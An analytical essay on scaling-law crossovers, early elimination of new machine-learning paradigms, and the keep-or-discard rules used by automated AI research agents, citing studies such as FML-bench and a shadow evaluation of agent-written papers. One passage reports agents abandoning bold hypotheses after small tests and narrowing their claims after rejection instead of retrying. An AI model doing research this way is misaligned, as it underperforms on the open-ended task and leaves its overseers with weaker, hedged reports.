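A newcomer with a larger $A$ than the incumbent starts behind. If its $a$ is also larger, it overtakes the incumbent at $C^*$. Otherwise, it never catches up.

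Suppose the incumbent's loss is $20\,C^{-0.05}$ and the newcomer's is $50\,C^{-0.07}$. The crossover is then at $2.5^{50}$, or about $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Training operations | Incumbent's loss | Newcomer's loss | Newcomer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2.52 | 2.75 | 9% worse |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.24 | 2.34 | 4% worse |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.00 | 1.99 | about level |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.78 | 1.69 | 5% better |
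| $10^{22}$ | 1.59 | 1.44 | 9% better |

A single modern graphics chip would take roughly an hour to do the computing in the first row and a year to do that in the last. Even small differences in loss take a lot of computing to close. To match the newcomer's loss of 1.44, the incumbent would need about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, seven times as many as the newcomer. At the top of the table the incumbent is ahead, and the newcomer needs 3.5 times as much computing to match it.

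### Successive halving

People with many candidates to test seldom train them all fully. A popular shortcut is successive halving, which trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest further and repeats this until one is left. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) uses it to study how well early scores predict later ones.

Suppose a laboratory has sixteen candidates: the newcomer from the table, the incumbent, and fourteen variants of the incumbent with losses up to 3 percent higher. The laboratory trains all sixteen for $10^{18}$ operations, the best eight for $10^{19}$, and so on until it trains a single winner for $10^{22}$. The whole search takes about $1.25 \times 10^{22}$ operations, even if every run starts from scratch. Training all sixteen for the full $10^{22}$ would take $1.6 \times 10^{23}$, so eliminating candidates early saves 92 percent of the operations.

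The newcomer comes last at the first cut and is eliminated. If the laboratory makes its first cut at $10^{19}$ instead, the newcomer is still eliminated, because it is 4 percent behind the incumbent and behind every variant. The search ends with a loss of 1.59 when 1.44 was available. The laboratory records only that the newcomer scored worst of sixteen.

Still, a 92 percent saving allows a lot of further searching. Whether the laboratory was wrong to use the shortcut depends on how often a candidate that ranks last early on would eventually have ranked first.

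### Extrapolating the slope

The laboratory could instead rank candidates by extrapolating their performance curves. The newcomer's gap shrinks from 9 percent at $10^{18}$ to 4 percent at $10^{19}$. If the measurements are exact, the laboratory can find exactly where the curves cross by extending a straight line through those points.

Real losses vary with the random start and the training settings. Suppose each of the four measured losses has an independent error of 1 percent. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' losses is 0.087 at $10^{18}$ and 0.041 at $10^{19}$, so the gap closes by 0.046 for each tenfold increase in computing. That rate depends on all four measurements, so its standard error is $\sqrt{4} \times 0.01 = 0.02$.

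With the gap at $10^{19}$ fixed at 0.041, the crossover depends only on the rate. It comes at about $4 \times 10^{19}$ if the true rate is one standard error higher (0.066), and at about $4 \times 10^{20}$ if it is one standard error lower (0.026). If the rate is two standard errors lower, the crossover comes beyond $10^{25}$, a thousand times the laboratory's largest run. In about one comparison in a hundred, the errors would make the gap appear to be widening.

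Measuring over a longer range, with losses at $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$, cuts the error in the rate to a third and narrows the one-standard-error range to between 6 and 11 times $10^{19}$. The extra runs use almost no compute. But the calculation assumes that each curve follows a single power law throughout, and real curves sometimes don't.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), from Google DeepMind, compares a standard way of training Transformers with a modified one, which used a different non-linear function, pulled the weights more strongly towards zero and rescaled each update. The modified version did better in small tests. Power laws fitted to five models of each kind, the largest trained with $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, predicted that the standard version would overtake it between $4 \times 10^{21}$ and $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. It did so between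 $2 \times 10^{20}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$, less than a tenth of the predicted amount, and Xiao could not explain why. OpenAI has reported accurate predictions across increases in computing of a thousandfold or more, but these were for GPT-4, a design it knew well, and developers of a new approach have much less experience to draw on.

Performance is hard to predict for small methods too. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) tried fifteen formulas for extending the learning curves of standard classifiers to larger training sets, and also tried assuming that the error would stay the same. That assumption beat every formula with up to 80 percent of the data already in use. It did poorly with less than 20 percent, which is closer to the position of someone judging a new method.

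### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language programs used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs' scaling curves to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

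They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. One set of Transformers was modern, and a "retro" set omitted four refinements introduced after 2017. They then fitted a power law to each design's best results at $10^{16}$ operations and above.

| | $A$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
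| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to 2017 computing budgets gives a ratio of about 77, although nobody trained an LSTM that far in these experiments.

Like the invented newcomer, the Transformer has a larger $A$ and a larger $a$. But by the formula, the curves cross at around $10^{13}$ operations, a thousandth of the smallest run in the fit. By $10^{16}$ the modern Transformer's reducible loss was already about 2.8 and the LSTM's about 3.4. A laboratory that could run only tiny experiments would have picked the right design but badly underestimated how much better it was. This fits the history, since the Transformer beat the best published translation systems in the paper that introduced it,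 and nobody had to overlook a weak early score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method could do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they found none in their experiments.

The refinements behaved differently. Most saved less than a factor of two individually, and those that worked equally well at every size saved less than a factor of ten combined. The retro and modern curves have almost the same slope, which suggests that a small test is a fair guide to a refinement. However, the study includes only refinements that people kept. People would probably have abandoned a change that helped small models but harmed large ones, like the one Xiao tested, before anyone thought of including it.

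The extrapolated figures are rough. When the curves are extended to 2023 compute levels and combined with some estimates from other research, they imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's slopes 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the losses at $10^{16}$ at their measured values, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

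### Challengers that faded

By 2022 the Transformer was the incumbent. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested it against its challengers. Some of these were modified Transformers, and others replaced attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others, with something simpler. The team trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, the largest with tens of billions of parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps, then trained them further on language tasks.

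These are the losses of six of the designs after the first stage of training. The last column is the slope of a line fitted to each design's results against compute, so a higher number means the design improved more as compute increased.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
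| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.25 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.73 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.67 | – | 0.50 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the plain Transformer at the tiny size and behind it at every larger size. On SuperGLUE it led by 57.1 to 56.9 at the tiny size and trailed by 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest. Its tiny version also had about a fifth more parameters, which may account for its lead. Lightweight convolutions were 1 percent behind the plain Transformer at the smallest size and 17 percent behind at the largest. The Performer, which simplifies attention to save computing on long texts, improved by about 3 percent between the base and large sizes, while the plain Transformer improved by 8 percent.

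The plain Transformer improved faster with added computing than any other design in the study, so a laboratory that chose by slope rather than by early scores would have stayed with this incumbent. Small tests can hide a newcomer's strength, as they partly did with the Transformer when it was new, but they can also make a challenger look stronger than it proves to be at larger scale.

But the slopes depend on how researchers measure and build the models. The Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layers several times, had a steeper slope than the plain Transformer (0.56 against 0.47) when plotted against the number of parameters instead of compute. Part of the difference may come from its largest version, in which Tay and colleagues made one kind of layer more than ten times as wide as before.

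The Switch Transformer better illustrates the risk of eliminating designs early. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each word to only one of them. It did very well at small sizes, partly because it had many more parameters, but its largest model did worse than the next largest, which gave it one of the flattest slopes. Tay and colleagues caution that they had scaled the largest model badly. Many leading language models now use mixtures of experts, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computing needed by about a factor of two. Anyone who had eliminated designs by slope in 2022 would have dropped a successful idea largely because of one badly scaled model.

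### How often curves cross

The best counts of crossings come from older classifiers, because researchers can train these thousands of times. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear method, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The learning curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and naive Bayes, an even simpler method, crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

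Crossings in 40 to 50 percent of cases would make early elimination very risky. But both comparisons were between a simple method and a more flexible one, where crossings are to be expected. Viering and Loog also cite two papers suggesting that curves don't cross, one of them about deep learning. They note that the datasets in the other paper may have been too small to reach the crossing point. Small datasets could also have hidden some crossings in the counts above.

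Mohr and colleagues compared every pair of 20 classifiers on around 200 datasets and found that a method's chance of overtaking a rival that started better depended heavily on which method it was. Random forests and boosted trees were very likely to do so, while the perceptron, a simple linear classifier from the 1950s, hardly ever did. An early score is therefore more informative to someone who knows what kind of method produced it. People can look up how an established method's curves usually behave, but a new paradigm has no such record.

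Yan and colleagues extended the collection to 32 methods and 265 datasets and used it to test successive halving. They picked five methods whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do. In the first group, halving nearly always found the best method or the runner-up. In the second group, halving missed both in about 80 percent of cases when the first cut came after only 16 training examples. Choosing one of the five at random would have done better, missing both 60 percent of the time. Halving worked much better for this group when the first cut came after 59 examples.

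They chose that group because its curves cross, so 80 percent is not a typical failure rate. Still, the result shows that a modest delay before the first cut can matter a lot. TabNet, a neural network for tables and one of the newer methods in the collection, performed poorly with little data and then often improved suddenly with more. Yan and colleagues suspect that its standard settings suit only large datasets. A smooth curve fitted to its early scores would have missed the jump.

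Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for new kinds of language model, which cost far more to train, but there are individual examples of curves that cross. In 2025 Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues compared text diffusion with the usual word-by-word method when both had to reuse a limited supply of text. The word-by-word method did better with little computing, but diffusion overtook it when there was enough for many passes over the same text. Both used Transformers, so the crossing was between two ways of training rather than two kinds of network.

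### Immature in scale or in development

A new approach may score badly because nobody has trained it at a large enough size, or because nobody has worked out how to build and train it properly. More computing power fixes the first problem. The second lasts until someone supplies the missing component or know-how, as when adding two lines of arithmetic doubled a neural network's score on Caltech-101.

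A scaling curve describes a design as it was when measured. Suppose the first version of the newcomer with a loss of $50\,C^{-0.07}$ lacks a component, which raises its loss by 10 percent at every size, to $55\,C^{-0.07}$. At $10^{19}$ operations it is then 15 percent behind the incumbent instead of 4 percent, and the crossover moves later by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, to $9 \times 10^{21}$. If the lack of the component also flattens the curve, so that $a$ is 0.05, the newcomer's curve runs parallel to the incumbent's and they never cross. A laboratory with perfect measurements would correctly conclude that this version will never catch up, but it could be wrong to conclude the same about the approach.

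One of Xiao's experiments shows how easily people could mistake a problem that further development would fix for a limit on how far a design can scale. As a series of Transformers grew wider with the learning rate held constant, their loss fell steadily until around $10^{20}$ operations and then jumped above the trend. Normalizing two of the quantities inside the attention mechanism removed the jump. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to the width also stabilized training, and it gave better results at large widths with or without the normalization. At small widths, the two learning-rate rules had performed almost equally well. Xiao warns that "good ideas may be killed owing to insufficient hyperparameter tuning" (hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate) and that weak baselines can make poor ideas look good.

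People have had years to find such faults in the incumbent. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on bigger models and relatively little on more text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction alone reduces the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 computing budgets. If the most heavily studied design in the field was being trained so inefficiently, a new design with twenty researchers probably is too.

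The LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison may have been disadvantaged in the same way. The standard LSTM recipe included dropout, which had helped when text was scarce but did harm when web text was plentiful. Removing it cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that more tuning at every size might have improved the LSTM's slope. They add that finding the best way to scale Transformers took the whole field years, and that another architecture might need as much effort.

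They also left out later versions of the LSTM, including the xLSTM, which Maximilian Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a larger memory and a new way of controlling what is stored in it. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck and colleagues trained versions with up to 7 billion parameters and found that they scaled better than Transformers in typical uses, with an advantage that grew with the length of the text. Beck and colleagues had designed the xLSTM, so they had every reason to tune it well. Even so, the result would have been hard to predict from the old LSTM's curve, which falls further behind the Transformer's as computing increases.

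A newcomer with a bad curve does not necessarily deserve more money. Its supporters can always say that a component is missing, and they will usually be wrong. Tay and colleagues advise caution about staking an expensive run on a design that changes attention drastically, which is sensible for whoever is paying. But the fault in Xiao's Transformers appeared only once the models were large. If nobody pays for large runs of an unfamiliar design, faults of that kind will stay hidden and unfixed.

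## How AI research agents decide what to keep

A research agent that runs a hundred experiments overnight has to decide what to do with each result. Developers usually code this decision as a fixed rule, and current rules treat a disappointing new idea quite differently.

### Greedy hill-climbing

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) keeps only the changes that improve its score, a method computer scientists call greedy hill-climbing. The agent may rewrite anything in the file that contains the model and its training procedure, including the architecture, but not the file that measures the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Karpathy chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how a model divides words into pieces, which makes comparisons between architectures fair. Each run takes five minutes, so the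 agent can complete about 100 experiments overnight.

*FML-bench* describes a rule under which the agent may try several times to repair a program that crashes, but drops one that runs and scores badly. If an idea makes results worse at first, the agent therefore discards it as soon as its run ends.

In five minutes, a modern graphics chip does roughly $10^{17}$ operations. The hypothetical newcomer with a loss of $50\,C^{-0.07}$ would be 14 percent behind its incumbent at that point and overtake it only after about 80 hours on the same chip. Karpathy acknowledges this limit and presents it as an advantage, saying the agent finds the best model for the owner's machine "in that time budget".

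Greedy climbing also has trouble with changes that only work together. Suppose a new way of normalizing the network and a higher learning rate each lower accuracy by one point alone, but together raise it by three. The agent tries each, undoes each, and finds the combination only if it makes both edits at once. A language model can do that, because it may have learned that the two work together. But a new paradigm can require dozens of such changes, and the agent would have to get most of them right in one attempt.

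### Best-first tree search

An agent that uses tree search keeps its old experiments and can go back to them. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) use this method to take a machine-learning project from a first idea to a finished paper. Each experiment is a node in the tree, and each revision of it is a new branch. Sometimes the agent picks a node whose code failed and tries to debug it. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node based on the scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

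A weak idea stays in the tree, but the agent works on stronger ones first and may never return to it. The search has four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. At the end of each stage, the language model picks the best node and the next stage starts from that node alone, so an idea that is behind at that point gets no further work.

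The agent also tunes the baseline before it starts the main research, so a new idea in the third stage competes with a program that has already been tuned, and gets no tuning stage of its own. This is where Xiao's warning that good ideas may fail for lack of tuning applies. The language model could allow for this, for instance by noticing that a weak design was still improving quickly when its run ended. *FML-bench* tests a version of the agent in which the model can't do so, because that version always chooses the node with the best score.

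A failed idea can at least leave a public record. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. That paper reported that a technique meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways brought no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

### Archives of variants

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods while its underlying language model stays the same. The system tests each new version on coding problems and adds it to an archive whatever its score, provided that it runs and can still edit code. The system then picks a version from the archive at random to modify next. Every version has some chance of being picked, but the odds are better for those that score well and have few descendants.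 For example, a version that solves 30 percent of the problems and has no descendants is more likely to be chosen than one that solves 40 percent and has nine.

Over 80 rounds, the best version's score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Two of that version's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy search, which keeps a new version only if it improves the score, would have discarded both, though it might have reached the same score by another route.

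Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, and it did worse. This is limited evidence for archives, because the system without one always modified its latest version, even when the score had just fallen, so one bad rewrite held back everything after it. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system so that it can also rewrite its own method of self-improvement, makes the same kind of comparison. An archive may well beat building on the latest version, but neither comparison includes an agent that builds on the best version so far, as Autoresearch does. The dips were also in the performance of tools around an unchanged language model, so they aren't closely comparable to the shortcomings of an immature paradigm.

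*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a whole clade, meaning a version and all its descendants. Its developers had noticed that a version's own coding score was often a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. The system therefore separates how well a version works now from whether it is worth developing further, which Autoresearch treats as the same thing. The clade measure only works once a version has some descendants, so somebody or something has to let a weak version produce its first few.

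Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, use ranks instead of raw scores to decide how often a candidate gets another try. Among $N$ candidates, the one with rank $r$ has the probability

$$p(r) = \frac{(N-r+1)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{1/T}},$$

where a lower $T$ favours the leaders more strongly. With sixteen candidates and $T = 1$, the best has a 12 percent chance of being the next choice and the worst has 1 chance in 136. Over 100 choices from the same sixteen, the worst has about an even chance of getting at least one more try. At $T = 0.5$ that chance drops to 6 percent. A newcomer in last place is still in the population, but one more try may be all it gets, and real populations keep growing.

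Hambardzumyan and colleagues also point out that inferior programs can survive by luck, because scores vary with the random start and the division of the data. Luck can hurt newcomers as well. If an agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference and keeps the best score, that score will typically be about two and a half standard deviations too high. A newcomer as good as the incumbent then has only a 1 in 101 chance of beating the recorded score, unless the agent measures the incumbent again.

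*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) has a language model choose which past experiments to build on. The model sees the score and hypothesis of every experiment and can open the code and training curves of any of them. It could therefore spot a design that scored badly but was still improving, which a rule based on final scores can't do. But when the model listed ideas and then chose one, it tended to take the first, so the developers had a separate program pick one at random.

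### A controlled comparison

Until recently it was hard to tell which rule worked best, because each agent had its own code editor and other software. *FML-bench* gave six agents the same language model and editor, so that only their strategies differed. The 18 tasks include training a network under a privacy guarantee, making a language model forget what it has learned about certain people, and recognizing digits when misleading colours change. Each task starts from an established method with working code. The agents had 100 steps per task and did every task three times, and no validation run took more than 40 minutes.

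The score is the improvement over the starting method divided by the gap between the worst and best possible results. The team also divided the tasks into nine where changes to the code often helped and nine where they seldom did. The averages below for each half are calculated from the published scores for individual tasks.

| Agent | Strategy | Gains frequent | Gains rare | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
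| AI Scientist-v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search, mostly greedy | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving populations | 0.239 | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | Separate ideas, one after another | 0.231 | 0.033 | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search with an exploration bonus | 0.219 | 0.044 | 0.132 |

Overall, the simplest strategy in *FML-bench*, greedy search, practically tied with the most elaborate one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which more advanced search methods also failed to clearly beat greedy ones, although noisy scores made that result less clear. In *FML-bench*, the greedy agent came first where gains were frequent, but where they were rare, its average was about half that of the best tree search, and three other agents also beat it.

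I would not lean too hard on that split.

The team made it after the experiments, using the agents' results. More than half of the tree search's lead on the harder tasks comes from the task about misleading colours, where its score varied a lot from round to round.

The team then built a seventh agent that starts greedily and, once its score hasn't improved for a while, branches out from several of its best earlier programs. This agent averaged 0.208, the highest of the seven. That fits the idea that breadth helps once the easy gains run out, but the margin is small. On one task, the tree search's results varied so much between rounds that chance could easily move its overall average by 0.01.

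Across all 324 runs of the original six agents, early gains correlated with a high final score, but the diversity of an agent's programs did not. Good agents could still improve late in a run. The greedy agent found its best program, on average, at step 91 of 100, although *FML-bench* describes the successful pattern as early convergence. The correlations pool all the tasks, and an easy task produces both early gains and a high final score for any agent, so part of the link probably reflects the tasks rather than the strategies.

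The result about diversity has little bearing on new paradigms. Every task begins with an incumbent that works, and an agent earns points only by beating it within 100 steps. An agent could spend all 100 steps on a new kind of learning system and raise its accuracy from 10 to 80 percent. If the starting method is at 85 percent, the agent scores 0, even if another 50 steps would have taken the new system to 95. Time spent on an idea that matures after step 100 can therefore only lower an agent's score, however valuable the idea becomes later. The 40-minute limit also excludes any design that needs a longer run to show its advantage. Because the agents could edit only certain files, the team mostly measured diversity among modifications of one method.

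### Research without a score to climb

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something closer to a real project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. They call this method a shadow evaluation. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted beyond what a pretrained network such as TabPFN can handle.

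Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time and full web access. The agents did the engineering almost without help, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but that the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow.

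Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Each agent had begun with its boldest hypothesis, so rejecting ideas quickly left it with the weakest. David Africa, one of the original authors, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

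The agents had rejected these ideas based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. A small test often misses a real effect. If an idea has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the test detects a real effect 30 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to 16 percent. A larger test that detects real effects 90 percent of the time would lower it to under 3 percent. Nobody knows whether the abandoned ideas would have worked, but the agents could have found out more, since both finished with over half of their model credits unspent.

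The two agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although they could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failures. No selection rule forced this behavior, so an agent can evidently reject new approaches too early even when it has no score to raise.

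As a check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. It also failed to produce a new contribution, but it used its budget differently, spending most of its time trying one hypothesis after another and beginning to test a candidate at a larger scale only when most of its credits were gone. It used up all $3,000 in just over two days. Trying more ideas didn't help, because they still got only small tests.

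Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But they have published the reviews and many of the logs, and the failures they describe are not subtle. A more serious limitation is that the results describe what agents could do in the middle of 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

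### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how much the company's researchers rely on agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing complex code for inference (running a finished model).

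This unevenness could put new kinds of model at a disadvantage. An incumbent model already has good inference code, so an agent can test a small change to the model without writing much code. A new kind of model may need its own inference code. If the agent writes that code badly, the model runs slowly or gives wrong answers, and the low score alone doesn't show whether the idea or the code is at fault.

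Also in November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. A well-specified task has a clear measure of success, which the questions in the shadow evaluations lacked. The two findings are compatible, because agents can help improve an existing kind of model much faster and still be poor at deciding whether a new kind deserves more time. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI progress may not depend on the open-ended research they tested.

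### Searches for new architectures

Some teams have used agents to try to invent new kinds of model. In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues presented ASI-Arch, in which language models propose a network design, write the code, train it and study the result. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU hours, and the team reported 106 state-of-the-art designs.

All 106 of ASI-Arch's designs use linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. Researchers had been developing such models for years, and ASI-Arch started from one of them, DeltaNet. It also tested its ideas on very small models first and took only the promising ones further, so it would probably have dropped early any design whose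 advantages appear only in larger models.

Genesys, which Junyan Cheng, Peter Clark and Kyle Richardson introduced in 2025, searched more widely. It used language models to recombine and alter the components of several known types of language model, and trained 1,062 new designs. The best of these beat GPT-2 and Mamba2, two established designs, on six of nine common benchmarks. Genesys tested designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters and trained fewer at each larger size, another form of early elimination.

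All of these designs are still neural networks that learn by backpropagation to predict the next piece of text. Whether they belong to one paradigm depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm. A specialist might see linear attention as a real departure from the Transformer, but under Dotan and Milli's definition of a model type, all of these designs are deep learning.

The developers chose the starting points and the components, so it would be unfair to conclude that the agents lacked imagination. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had set much looser limits with AutoML-Zero, which began with empty programs and evolved them from basic mathematical operations, without a language model. On small image tasks it arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. This shows that an automated search can discover a successful paradigm from almost nothing. But people already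 had that paradigm, and a search that scores programs on small image tasks would favour whatever does well on them.

### Fewer different ideas

A selection rule can protect only the ideas that an agent proposes, so replacing a greedy rule with an archive does not help an agent whose proposals are all alike. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) separates two abilities that people tend to conflate when they complain that such systems lack taste. Generative taste is how often a system proposes something new before it has seen any score, and evaluative taste is how closely its scores match the real quality of the work.

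In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in natural language processing. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic were left, or 5 percent. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so generating another thousand would have added few.

The duplication is less serious than it sounds, because two hundred different ideas on one topic is more than most researchers have, and duplicates are easy to remove. In the same study, expert reviewers judged the model's ideas to be more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea, without choosing whether it came from a person or the model. After the work was done, reviewers lowered their scores for the model's ideas much more than for the human ones, so an idea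 that looks original on paper may not lead to useful research.

Repetition is a bigger problem if many laboratories rely on the same few models. In a large group of researchers, someone can usually see what another misses, but copies of one agent share the same blind spots. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped, because such models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, as Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in 2025.

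The broadest evidence on narrowing comes from human scientists. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. AI tools work best where data are already plentiful, so scientists who use them have a reason to work on the same data-rich problems.

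A contraction of under 5 percent is modest, and the study can't establish that AI caused it, because scientists who took up AI early may already have preferred popular topics. Nearly all of the papers date from before research agents existed, so the figure describes people who used AI as a tool and chose their own topics.

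## The argument that automation would eliminate newcomers

Many research agents drop whatever scores badly, and most of what they propose is a variation on something that already works. If agents take over most research, new paradigms might stop reaching maturity. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Valuable new paradigms usually start behind on the incumbent's benchmarks.
2. Automated research keeps or drops candidates according to those benchmarks.
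3. Once automated research has dropped an idea, hardly anyone revives it.
4. Research led by people would have kept more of these newcomers.

The argument needs the fourth premise, which compares agents with people. Without it, the other three show only that agents make a mistake that people may make just as often. The first premise is stronger than the argument requires. Even if only one valuable paradigm in five started behind, losing those would still be serious.

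### Strong and weak debuts

There is little evidence for the word "usually" in the first premise, because people remember the slow starters that won. Some successors did well from the start. When Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017, it scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, which measures how closely a program's wording matches human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4, so an agent that kept only improvements would have kept the Transformer immediately.

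Whether this counts as a strong start depends on when one dates the beginning. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, trace the Transformer back to attention, which researchers first added to recurrent networks to improve translation. When Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues did this in 2014, their best system scored 28.5 on a test of English-to-French translation, compared with 33.3 for the established phrase-based system. Their system scored slightly higher only on sentences whose words were all in its vocabulary.

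The same design can also start well in one field and badly in another. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied an almost unmodified Transformer to photographs. It did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, but outperformed them when trained first on 300 million images. By 2022, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li, Transformers held the top five places on ImageNet.

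So the evidence supports a weaker premise, that some valuable newcomers initially perform worse than the incumbent, which is enough for the argument. But the Transformer's history suggests that automation would be fairly unlikely to eliminate some newcomers. Adding attention to a recurrent network improved its translations, and removing the recurrent part three years later improved them again. A greedy agent could have taken both steps, because each raised the score of the best neural system. The newcomers most at risk are those that can't be developed within the incumbent and have to replace most of it at once.

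### Changing the yardstick

The second premise accurately describes many current agents. One objection is that people can change the benchmark. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure progress in language models, and their exchange gives some idea of what changing the benchmark would do.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For safety, Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI also uses perplexity to track its own research, so the choice of measure matters for newcomers too.

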